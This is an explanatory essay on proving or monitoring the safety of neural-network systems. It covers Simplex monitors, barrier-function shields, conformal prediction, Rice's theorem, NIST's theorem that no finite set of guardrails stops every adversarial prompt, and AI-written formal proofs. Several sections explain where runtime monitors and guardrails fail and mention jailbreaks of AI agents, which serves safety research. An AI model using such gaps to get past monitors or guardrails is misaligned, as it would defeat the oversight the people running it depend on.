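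In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) moved to the full, nonlinear equations and to grids with 57 to 793 buses. During training, they calculated upper bounds on the worst violations and adjusted the network to reduce them. This substantially reduced the worst-case violations without making the predictions less accurate. Ordinary training already penalized violations of the grid's limits, so the improvement probably came from training on proven worst cases rather than from adding more physics. They report verifying every operating limit, meaning that they proved how large each violation could be, not that there were none.

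The choice of outputs also affects what Giraud and colleagues can prove. One of their networks predicts the power stations' settings, and a separate solver then finds voltages that balance the grid exactly, but bound propagation cannot pass through that solver. The other network predicts all the voltages directly, and fixed formulas turn these into currents and power flows. Its limits are easier to verify, but the voltages may correspond to a slightly different demand from the real one. Giraud and colleagues accept a mismatch of up to 1% across the whole grid.

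### When the physics is wrong or irrelevant

A hard constraint can make a correct prediction wrong. At the water junction, the inflow of 10 litres a second is a meter reading. If the meter reads 1 litre too low, the true inflow is 11, and the network's original flows of 6 and 5 may have been right. The projection would then replace them with 5.5 and 4.5. If the junction leaked, the law itself would be incomplete because it would omit the escaping water. Spotorno and colleagues warn that forcing a model to obey wrong physics can be worse than leaving the physics slightly inaccurate.

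*Learning with Embedded Linear Equality Constraints via Variational Bayesian Inference* (Marsh, Chachuat and del Rio Chanona, 2026) allows for noisy sensors by letting the network learn how strictly each law should hold. In a test on a simulated battery with realistic measurement noise, the network learned a tight tolerance for the voltage law and a much looser one for the energy balance, whose measurements were noisier. Violations of both laws fell at least a hundredfold compared with an ordinary network of the same kind. This approach treats noisy data more realistically, but it no longer guarantees that the laws hold exactly.

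Physical constraints are most useful when the danger is a physical quantity, such as the current in a power line. They don't help with harms that break no physical law. A car that hits a pedestrian still obeys the laws of motion, and a recipe for a poisonous gas can conserve mass. Conservation laws also don't distinguish a language model's true sentences from its false ones.

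## Can a runtime monitor keep a system safe when its network is unproved?

Engineers can often prevent a physical harm, such as a collision, without proving anything about the network that controls the machine. They build a simpler system that blocks the network's dangerous commands.

### The Simplex design

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the machine, although nobody has proved it safe. A backup controller performs less well but is simple enough to prove safe. A monitor switches control between them. Engineers first used the design to try out new controllers on dangerous machines and to update control software while it was running. *GURU* (2026) cites later uses in flight control and spacecraft.

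The monitor must switch to the backup while the machine is still in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the backup would keep it safe from then on. If the machine starts in a recoverable state, and the monitor leaves the network in control only when every state the machine could reach before the next check is also recoverable, then the machine never leaves the recoverable states. The proof uses the same kind of induction as the proof of the adder.

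This argument does not depend on the network, so it holds for a network of any size. It holds even if a faulty chip corrupts the network's output, as long as the monitor and the backup run on separate hardware that works.

For example, suppose a car is driving towards a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s and the backup brakes at 5 m/s². The stopping distance is

v²/(2 × 5) = 20²/10 = 40 metres.

If the brakes take 0.1 seconds to respond, the car travels another 2 metres before braking, so the monitor must act with at least 42 metres left. This assumes the car does not accelerate during the delay. If it were still accelerating at 3 m/s², it would need about 43.2 metres.

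The monitor must also allow for the time between checks. At a steady 20 m/s, a car with 43 metres left can still stop, but if the next check is 0.1 seconds later, only 41 metres will remain, which is too few to stop. A monitor that checks ten times a second therefore has to switch whenever less than 44 metres remain.

The guarantee holds only if the car can brake at least as hard as assumed. On a wet road that limits deceleration to 2.5 m/s², a car that starts its emergency stop 44 metres from an obstacle still hits it at almost 14 m/s. Assuming a wet road at all times would prevent this, but the car would then brake far too early on dry roads.

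The monitor also needs an accurate distance to the obstacle. If it gets the distance from the same camera network that steers the car, and that network misses the obstacle, the monitor won't act. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the design to perception for this reason. Running several copies of one network helps little because they share its design faults, so the paper favours combining different algorithms or sensors.

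Even good sensors are noisy, and some quantities have no sensor. Xiang (2021), in *Run-Time Safety Monitoring of Neural-Network-Enabled Dynamical Systems*, presents a monitor that estimates a lower and an upper limit for each quantity. It passes these limits through two modified copies of the network, in a way similar to interval bound methods, and corrects them with each new sensor reading. Xiang derives conditions under which the true values always stay between the limits, and tests the method on an adaptive cruise control system. A braking monitor could then use the lower limit on distance.

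### Shields and barrier functions

A Simplex monitor takes control away from the network. A shield can leave the network in control and change only its unsafe commands. Many shields use a control barrier function, a number h that is positive inside the safe set of states, zero at its edge and negative outside. The shield allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The closer the machine gets to the edge, the more slowly h may fall. If h starts at h₀, it is still at least h₀e^(−αt) after time t, which is never negative, so the machine never leaves the safe set.

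For the car, h can be the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop. If d is the distance to the obstacle and v the speed, then h = d − v²/10. With acceleration a, the distance shrinks at rate v and the stopping distance changes at rate va/5, so

dh/dt = −v(1 + a/5).

At 20 m/s with 50 metres left, h is 10. Taking α = 1 per second, the inequality becomes −20(1 + a/5) ≥ −10, which means a ≤ −2.5, so the car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder. With 60 metres left it may keep its speed but not accelerate, and with 40 metres left it must brake fully.

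The filter picks the allowed command closest to the network's, which means that it minimises

(a − network's command)²

subject to the inequality. If the network brakes at only 1 m/s² with 50 metres left, the filter raises this to 2.5. If the network brakes at 3 m/s², the filter changes nothing. When a machine takes several commands at once, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step, similar to the correction in a hard-constraint output layer.

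This h works because full braking gives dh/dt = 0, which satisfies the inequality everywhere in the safe set, so the filter always has at least one command available. A real filter would also need a margin for delays and for the time between commands.

Finding a suitable h is much harder for a complicated machine, so some engineers train a second network to serve as h. That network needs its own proof. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) proposes verifying such networks while the system runs.

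### A shield tested on eight simulated systems

Shi, He and colleagues tested a shield generator called Aegis (unrelated to ByteDance's AEGIS) in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (2024). They trained networks to control eight simulated systems, including a quadcopter, a self-driving car and a pole balanced on a cart. They ran each network 1,000 times, for 5,000 steps each time.

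The shields are very simple. For the quadcopter, a linear controller computes the command

κ = −0.48 × angle − 1.29 × angular speed.

If the network's command differs from κ by more than 0.59, the shield replaces it with κ.

Without a shield, the networks broke their safety limits in 79 of 1,000 runs on average, ranging from 7 for a line of four cars to 182 for the quadcopter. With shields, there were no violations. But the shielded systems took an average of 23.6 steps to settle, compared with 13.3 for the networks alone. The linear controllers alone took 25.1 steps, so shielding removed most of the networks' speed advantage. This is surprising, because the shields intervened only 313 times per 1,000 runs on average.

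The absence of violations in tests does not prove that the system is safe. Shi and colleagues verified that each linear controller is safe from every allowed starting state, using a model of the system that they inferred from its behaviour. But they chose thresholds, such as 0.59, by trying values in simulation. Nobody has proved that every command within the threshold is safe, or that the linear controller can recover from any state the network leaves the system in.

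The choice of threshold matters a great deal. With random thresholds, there were 117 violations per 1,000 runs, more than with no shield. A likely reason is that the linear controller often took over too late to recover.

An older method, VRL, comes closer to meeting the Simplex condition. Its shield predicts the next state and uses a barrier certificate, here a degree-four polynomial, to check that the state is safe. VRL also had no violations, but its shields added 2.2 times as much running time as those from Aegis and intervened 473 times per 1,000 runs. The extra running time and interventions seem acceptable in exchange for a proof, although the proof still depends on a correct model of the system.

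### Safety without progress

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider proved that monitors that can only observe a program and stop it can enforce only safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. They cannot enforce that something good eventually happens. For example, a car that never moves meets the requirement that it never hit anything, even though it never reaches its destination.

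A monitor can observe only what has happened so far. If a program must never send a message after reading a secret file, the monitor can stop it just before it sends one. But if a car must eventually reach its destination, the monitor can never establish that the car has failed, because it may still arrive later, and stopping the car would prevent it from arriving.

A Simplex monitor can do more because it can replace the network's commands with those of a backup controller. If engineers have proved that the backup always brings the car to rest, the monitor can ensure that the car eventually stops. It still cannot make the network finish the journey. Stopping is also not always safe. A drone in flight, for example, needs a backup that can hover or land.

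Some safety properties also cannot be monitored in practice. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that a property may depend on physical quantities that no sensor measures, or may take too long to check while the machine is moving.

### Monitoring activation patterns

The monitors described so far watch the machine, but others watch the network for signs of unfamiliar input. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) record which ReLUs in a late layer are active. For each label, they store the patterns of all training images that the network classified correctly. When the network labels a new image, the monitor raises an alarm if the image's pattern is not in the set for that label.

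Exact matching causes too many alarms, so the monitor can also accept patterns that differ from those seen in training by a few neurons. If training produced the pattern 001 in a layer of three neurons, a tolerance of one neuron adds 101, 011 and 000.

On handwritten digits, the network got 1.19% of the test images wrong, or 119 in 10,000. The results of Cheng and colleagues work out as follows:

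| Neurons allowed to differ | Alarms per 10,000 images | Wrong answers among them | Wrong answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 37 |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 100 |

A stricter monitor catches more errors but raises many more false alarms. The only strict guarantee is that when the monitor raises an alarm, no correctly classified training image with that label produced a similar pattern. The network may still be right, as it was for about two-thirds of the 60 alarms. It may also make errors that raise no alarm.

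The narrow guarantee still holds when the data change, because it concerns only the stored patterns, but the percentages no longer apply. If a network trained on summer camera images is used in snow, the rates of false alarms and missed errors could both be very different. A sudden rise in alarms can still help engineers notice that the network needs retraining.

A simpler check compares the operating conditions with a list of allowed ones. Torens and Gupta (2025) give examples for aircraft, such as a range of altitudes, certain hours of daylight, or no fog. Such a check is much easier to get right than one on the network's neurons, but it covers only the conditions that someone thought to list.

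### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a margin of error to a network's answer. Suppose a network estimates the distance to obstacles, and engineers measure its errors on 99 examples it was not trained on. They sort the errors by size, and the 95th smallest is 1.5 metres. If a new example comes from the same conditions, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th when sorted with the other 99. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the smallest 95, so the true distance is within 1.5 metres of the estimate at least 95% of the time.

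A braking monitor can subtract this margin from the network's estimate. If the network estimates 45 metres, the monitor uses 43.5, which is less than the required 44, and switches to the backup. For a network that assigns labels, the method returns a set of labels. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) shows pictures of squirrels for which the set contains the right label with 99% probability and is larger when the picture is harder.

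The method works for any network, however large, and needs no access to its weights. But the 95% is an average over all conditions. Suppose 90% of the examples are from clear days, when the margin is wide enough 99% of the time, and 10% are from foggy days, when it is wide enough only 59% of the time. The average is

0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59% = 95%.

If the car moves to a place where half the days are foggy, the figure falls to 79%, even though the network and the margin are unchanged. The National Academies report says that theory that assumes a fixed distribution fails when the distribution changes, as it always does in real applications. It recommends calibrating on data collected after deployment. This is fairly easy for some predictions, because the car's sensors can record where a pedestrian went a few seconds later.

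The guarantee also covers only one estimate at a time. At 95%, a network that makes 20 estimates a second will exceed its margin about once a second on average. A monitor that relies on every estimate in a journey being within the margin needs a far higher percentage, and establishing that percentage takes far more than 99 examples.

### Combining component and system guarantees

A monitor on a network says little about the car unless someone works out how the network's errors affect the car. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, proposed doing this in two steps. Engineers first analyse the whole system, mainly by simulating it with its surroundings, and write its requirements in a formal language. They then analyse the network together with a runtime monitor, and use the result in the system's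 requirements. At both levels the guarantee has the form

P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ,

which means that, with confidence above 1 − δ, the error is at most ε.

Their monitor groups past inputs into boxes according to the network's internal values. Some boxes stand for good decisions and others for bad ones. Suppose that 1,000 fresh inputs fall into a good box and the network gets 5 of them wrong. A standard inequality due to Hoeffding then limits the true error rate in that box to

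0.005 + √(ln(1/δ)/2,000).

At 99% confidence, the limit is about 5.3%, roughly ten times the observed rate. Other statistical methods give tighter limits, but establishing a very low error rate always takes a lot of data.

Errors that occur together make the second step harder. If a camera and a radar each miss 1% of pedestrians independently, both miss only 0.01% of them. If both sensors tend to fail in heavy rain, they could both miss as many as 1%. Bensalem and colleagues therefore use an average error rate for the network only when its failures are unrelated to those of other parts. Otherwise they require a separate guarantee for each input.

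They considered it infeasible in practice to guarantee no failures at all, because nobody can list everything that the surroundings might do. The Simplex argument does guarantee this, but only by assuming limits on the surroundings, such as how bad the road surface can get. Their own proposal had one guarantee for inputs inside a box and another for how often new inputs fall into the boxes, and they left combining the two to future work.

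Three years later, Zheng and colleagues still list combining evidence from different components as an open problem. They put a Simplex monitor at the centre of the system and use proofs, where possible, to set its thresholds. They accept that some thresholds will have to come from tests, but say that such a threshold is not a formal guarantee and that a change in the data may invalidate it. They also warn against merging proofs, statistics and test results into a single confidence score.

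### What aviation and road rules accept

Current rules generally require a documented argument backed by evidence, rather than a complete proof. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless cars, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument that the car poses no unreasonable risk. They also need an audited system for managing safety throughout the car's life, and must show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible (UN News, 2026).

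According to a session report published by GlobalAutoRegs, the draft regulation relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring of cars in service than on fixed pass/fail tests. A proved monitor and backup could be strong evidence in a safety case, but so could extensive testing. The industry specification ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), has a similar aim and does not cover deep neural networks in detail.

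Aviation is moving more slowly. A paper by the European Union's aviation safety agency for a conference of aviation authorities (EASA, 2026) distinguishes systems that assist people, systems that act under human oversight, and advanced automation with little or no human intervention. The agency expects evidence that a system works safely within a declared range of conditions, and a way to detect changes in the data after deployment.

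EASA published its first proposed rules in November 2025. They cover AI that assists or cooperates with people, but Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they leave reinforcement learning for later. Many learned controllers, including those in the Aegis experiment, are trained this way. EASA began to address reinforcement learning and advanced automation in draft guidance in June 2026. As of September, EASA had not yet responded to public comments on the first proposal, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

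The industry's own standard for machine learning in aircraft is late as well. In August 2025, the two bodies writing it, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), planned to publish it in June 2026, but *GURU* still described it as in development in November. Aircraft makers can already use runtime monitors, but they have no finished joint standard for certifying the learned components those monitors supervise.

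## What can neither proofs nor monitors establish?

Doubts about proving an AI system safe usually stem from four problems. Some questions about programs are undecidable, meaning no single algorithm can answer them for every program. Others can be answered in principle but would take too much work. Often nobody has stated precisely what the system should do. And every proof is about a mathematical model, which may leave out the part of the world where the harm happens. In 2026, AI has sharply reduced the work needed to produce proofs, but it has done much less about the other three problems.

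### Rice's theorem

The best-known undecidable question is whether a program will ever stop. Suppose a program H could always answer it. We could then write a program D that reads the text of any program P and uses H to predict whether P stops when given its own text as input. If H predicts that P stops, D runs forever, and if H predicts that P runs forever, D stops. Given its own text, D stops exactly when H predicts that it won't, so H is wrong about D, and no such H can exist.

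In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of what it computes, if some programs have that property and others lack it. Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of how the code is written, but it does cover almost everything people want to know about programs.

No tool can always tell whether a program prints the password. Such a tool could also decide whether any program P stops on an input x, which is impossible. It would only have to check a new program that runs P on x, discards the result, and then prints the password, because the new program prints the password exactly when P stops. The same construction works for other properties. If a program that never stops has the property, the new program is instead built to lack the property exactly when P stops.

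The theorem rules out a tool that handles every program, always gives an answer and is never wrong. Engineers can still prove a particular program correct, and a sound tool can leave hard cases undecided. A company can also refuse to run any program that arrives without a proof. Computers can check a finished proof reliably, but the company will turn away some harmless programs whose developers could not supply one.

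### Finite systems and agents that write programs

Rice's theorem concerns programs with no limit on their memory or running time. A fixed neural network that takes inputs of limited size and always finishes within a set time is a finite system, so a computer could in principle run it on every input and settle any precisely stated property of its outputs. The same is true of a chip, which has finitely many states.

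In practice, there are too many inputs to test them all, and the NP-completeness result means that some networks will probably be too hard for any verifier to check in a practical amount of time. The obstacle for circuits and fixed networks is therefore the amount of computation required, rather than undecidability.

An agent that writes and runs its own programs is closer to the general case. It could write a program that searches the whole numbers for a counterexample to an unsolved conjecture and deletes a file if it finds one. Anyone who could always predict whether such programs delete the file could settle every conjecture of this kind. Stopping each program after an hour makes the system finite again, but this makes prediction little easier, because a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 2 to the power of 137 billion possible states.

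Restricting the agent is much easier than predicting it. If no program has permission to delete the file, the file is safe whatever the agent writes, as long as the operating system works.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that the logical limits also apply to monitors, because AI models and their monitors both run on digital computers, which can compute only what a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can. It concludes that some cases need reference information from outside the system's own records. The braking monitor that relies on a faulty camera network is a simple example.

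### The theorem that NIST announced

On 9 June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced that its scientist Apostol Vassilev had proved that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules and filters meant to stop an AI system from giving out forbidden material, and an adversarial prompt is text written to get past them.

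*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. It starts from a checker that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a valid proof. The theorem covers only statements of the form "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is a prompt that the policy forbids.

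Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. So if the policy forbids infinitely many prompts, there are infinitely many forbidden prompts that no such program outputs. But when n is large, the checker can't confirm this for any of them.

To see why, suppose a program searches all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt x for which the checker accepts a proof that only programs longer than n bits can output x. Suppose this search program takes 10,000 bits, plus 20 bits to specify n = 1,000,000. If it found such an x, a 10,020-bit program would have output a prompt that was proved to need more than a million bits. The checker accepts only true statements, so the program never finds such an x and runs forever.

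The argument assumes unlimited prompt length and computing power. Vassilev notes that anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by putting a harmless sentence in front of it, which makes the set of forbidden prompts infinite. The search program also has to recognise forbidden prompts, so the proof assumes that a program can do the guardrail's main job.

A second theorem is meant for real systems, which accept only a limited amount of text. The number of forbidden prompts is then finite, so a complete list of them would be a perfect filter. Nobody has the resources to make that list, and Vassilev remarks that there are not enough on Earth to test every prompt. The second theorem's proof is also weaker. In one of its two cases, short programs can output every forbidden prompt, so the statement is false for every x and the checker misses no true statement by rejecting it.

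The larger difficulty is that neither theorem supports Vassilev's conclusion about jailbreaks (successful adversarial prompts), which is drawn in a single sentence. The truths that the checker cannot confirm are about the length of programs, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing the shortest program that outputs it. A system with a single guardrail that refuses every prompt cannot be jailbroken. To show that a useful system's guardrails must fail, a proof would have to assume that the system answers most harmless requests, and then show that it cannot always tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

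There are good practical reasons to expect it can't. Vassilev gives the example "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks", which could be a request for history, an academic discussion or instructions. The paper also cites a large public competition in which attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time.

NIST draws three recommendations from the result. Organisations should use red teams to look for working attacks before real attackers find them, keep updating their guardrails against newly found prompts, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. NIST reasons that the proof gives attackers no method for finding a working prompt, while each update blocks some prompts that used to work, so defenders can hope to make a new attack require more resources than attackers have. This advice is sound for any system whose builders cannot prove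 that its filters are complete, with or without the theorem.

### What proofs cost now

The operating-system core seL4 shows how much work a large proof used to take. As of 2009, its 8,700 lines of C code had required 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, or about half a person-day per line of code (Kleppmann, 2025, *Prediction*).

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), or about 1.5 million lines per library. No person could review that much, but people only need to read what the proofs establish.

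The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs programs on enormous numbers of generated inputs to look for crashes. Each test calls the library through a small program called an entry point. These tests supplied a ready-made specification, because they check that many inputs cause no crash, and the theorem to prove is that no input does. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs establish that for every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion (a check that the programmers wrote into the code). The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

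The guarantee has clear limits:

- It covers 239 entry points, so an application that uses a library in some other way may still crash it.
- It holds for a model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor. Most servers use other kinds of processor, for which the compiler produces different instructions.
- A program can exit normally with a wrong answer. An image decoder that turned every picture black would meet this specification.

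In a similar result, Theorem reports translating all 1,276 statements of a textbook from one proof assistant to another with about two person-days of human effort. It estimates that the work would have taken 2.75 person-years by hand. But the textbook and OSS-Fuzz cases are both favourable, because the statements and tests already existed.

*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, May 2026) still described verified code as too expensive for most production use. In August, Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod also described full proof as infeasible in normal practice. Anthropic's later results weaken the argument from labour costs, but they concern a no-crash property, which is far short of full correctness.

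Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod also point out that even if AI writes the proof, a proof about C or Rust code still needs a precise, well-tested definition of what every construct in the language means, and similar definitions for the operating system and the compiler's internal language. Many of these are missing or incomplete. Parts of the widely used compiler GCC even rely on incompatible assumptions about pointers, the values that record where data are stored. Each existing definition took a research group many years, and no single company gains enough from one to pay for it. As a cheaper first step, they recommend writing specifications as programs that check whether an observed behaviour is allowed. Developers can use these in ordinary tests immediately and in proofs later.

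Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) describes a study of the same name by the research institute RAND, which surveyed experts to determine whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on. RAND also conceived and funded a practical trial, described in Galois' *High Voltage*, in which Galois and the company Math, Inc. aim to verify real infrastructure code at commercial scale. The partners expect AI to shorten the work from person-years to person-days, but they have not yet demonstrated this at commercial scale.

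There may be little time for such trials. Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, expects full superintelligence in roughly two to three years, according to Tom Reed's summary of an interview. If he is right, AI may soon write much harder proofs, but people will have only a short time to decide what those proofs should establish.

### Specifications as the bottleneck

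Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that now that proofs are easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models. Their example is a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before anyone can prove it correct, someone has to decide whether items must leave in the order they arrived, which operations are indivisible, and whether the computer can run out of memory.

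Language models can write specifications too, but they make mistakes that a proof checker cannot detect. In one test that Tolmach and Klaus describe, researchers gave a model the deliberately false step "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct value is 5 × 9 = 45). The model translated the step into Lean but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the statement covers no cases, and Lean accepts it as true.

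Such errors are fairly common. In another study, 89.5% of an agent's Lean statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. When researchers asked Claude to describe the part of the database etcd that keeps its copies in agreement, it returned essentially the textbook version of the algorithm. The description passed every automatic check but bore little resemblance to etcd's code. Using another language model as a reviewer can catch some of these errors, but in a study of specifications for Rust programs, such reviewers missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

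A proof can't establish that its specification says what was intended, so people have to check that themselves, and this is harder when the specification is long. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to prove that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. A mathematician can check that statement in a minute. Specifications in cryptography are harder to check. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that most of the human labour went into the statements and definitions, which took dozens of rounds of review, and that a full protocol can mean auditing a thousand lines of Lean. This was still much easier than checking every argument by hand.

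In those cases a good specification exists or could be written. Mike Dodds argues in Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* that this isn't true of most software. A proved version of GCC would be extremely expensive, but people know what a compiler should do. Nobody can give a precise and coherent account of what a web browser should do, so a browser couldn't be proved correct at any price. Dodds suggests that useful specifications are mathematically simple and easy to reason about, with a clear boundary between the system and its surroundings. Users and designers agree on them, and they change little when the system does.

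A matrix multiplication kernel fits this description well, apart from rounding, but a chatbot that should be helpful and harmless hardly does. People disagree about which answers are harmful, and the same answer can be harmless to one reader and dangerous to another.

A monitor has the same problem, because it also needs a condition to check. A car's computer can compare the distance to an obstacle with the stopping distance, but there is no formula for deciding whether an answer is misleading. Companies can have a second language model judge the first one's answers, which may catch many bad ones, but nobody has proved anything about the second model.

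When engineers can't specify what a component should do, they can sometimes specify the behaviour of the whole machine instead. For example, nobody can prove that a car's neural network recognises all pedestrians in camera images, because nobody has a mathematical definition of a pedestrian. But engineers can require the car to keep a minimum distance from every object, then work out what the network must do to meet that requirement. This method works only if instruments can measure the harm.

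### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs to cover much more than software. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that people can control very powerful AI only if it runs on systems that provably meet human requirements. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out a general scheme with three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world; a specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

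The car with a backup brake is a very small example. Its world model is the formula for stopping distance, its specification is that the car never hits the obstacle, and its proof is the argument that the car never leaves the recoverable states. The dispute is over whether anything similar can work for an AI that designs medicines or runs a company.

Andrew Dickson thinks a proof cannot establish that an AI won't harm people, because nobody can model the physical world, or harm, well enough (*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, 2024). Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which to derive what an action will do to people.

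One proposal would require anyone who synthesises DNA to prove that it is safe for humans. Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such a proof would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds says that about 40% of human RNA is still unexplained, and that researchers recently found that some RNA in the gut assembles itself into rectangles for no known reason. Hatfield-Dodds still broadly supports using AI to build verified software.

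Supporters reply that physicists already know the basic laws behind everyday events, and that engineers have reliable models of materials, fluids and circuits. Critics answer that knowing the laws does not make it practical to calculate with them. Engineers use a different approximation for each problem, fit it to measurements, and add large safety margins for whatever it leaves out. A person who knew only the fundamental equations could not in practice predict how water freezes under high pressure. Prediction also requires knowing the starting conditions, such as the position of every defect in a chip or the state of every cell in a patient.

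Their better reply is that engineers can design machines to be easy to prove safe, instead of having to verify the world as it is. Programmers can similarly get around Rice's theorem by writing a program together with its proof. An untrusted AI could supply both a design and a proof, and a trusted program could check the proof, as already happens with AI-written Lean proofs. This approach suits AI hardware unusually well because designers choose the circuit and can prefer one with a simple proof.

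Designing a system to be easy to verify helps only with the parts being designed. Suppose a program must never damage anyone else's computer. It could send a series of ordinary-looking requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in a stranger's server. A proof that rules this out would need a model of every server the program might contact, including bugs that nobody has found. It is easy to prove that a program never contacts other computers, but that restriction may make it useless. Proving that a system never harms living things is harder still, because nobody knows everything the model would have to include.

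Dickson also predicted that AI would not improve the necessary models much until it was too late. The proofs of 2026 show that AI can already do much of the mathematical work, but they are not evidence that it can build an adequate model of a cell or a society. Claude's largest project needed only a model of a processor and an operating system.

Some supporters now argue only for protecting software, cryptography and chips against a specified class of attacks. They hope formally verified hardware could then firmly limit how much computing an AI can use. A proof could show that a chip's design never allows a program to run without a valid licence. This guarantee would still depend on the usual assumptions about manufacturing and tampering, and it would not limit an AI running on other chips.
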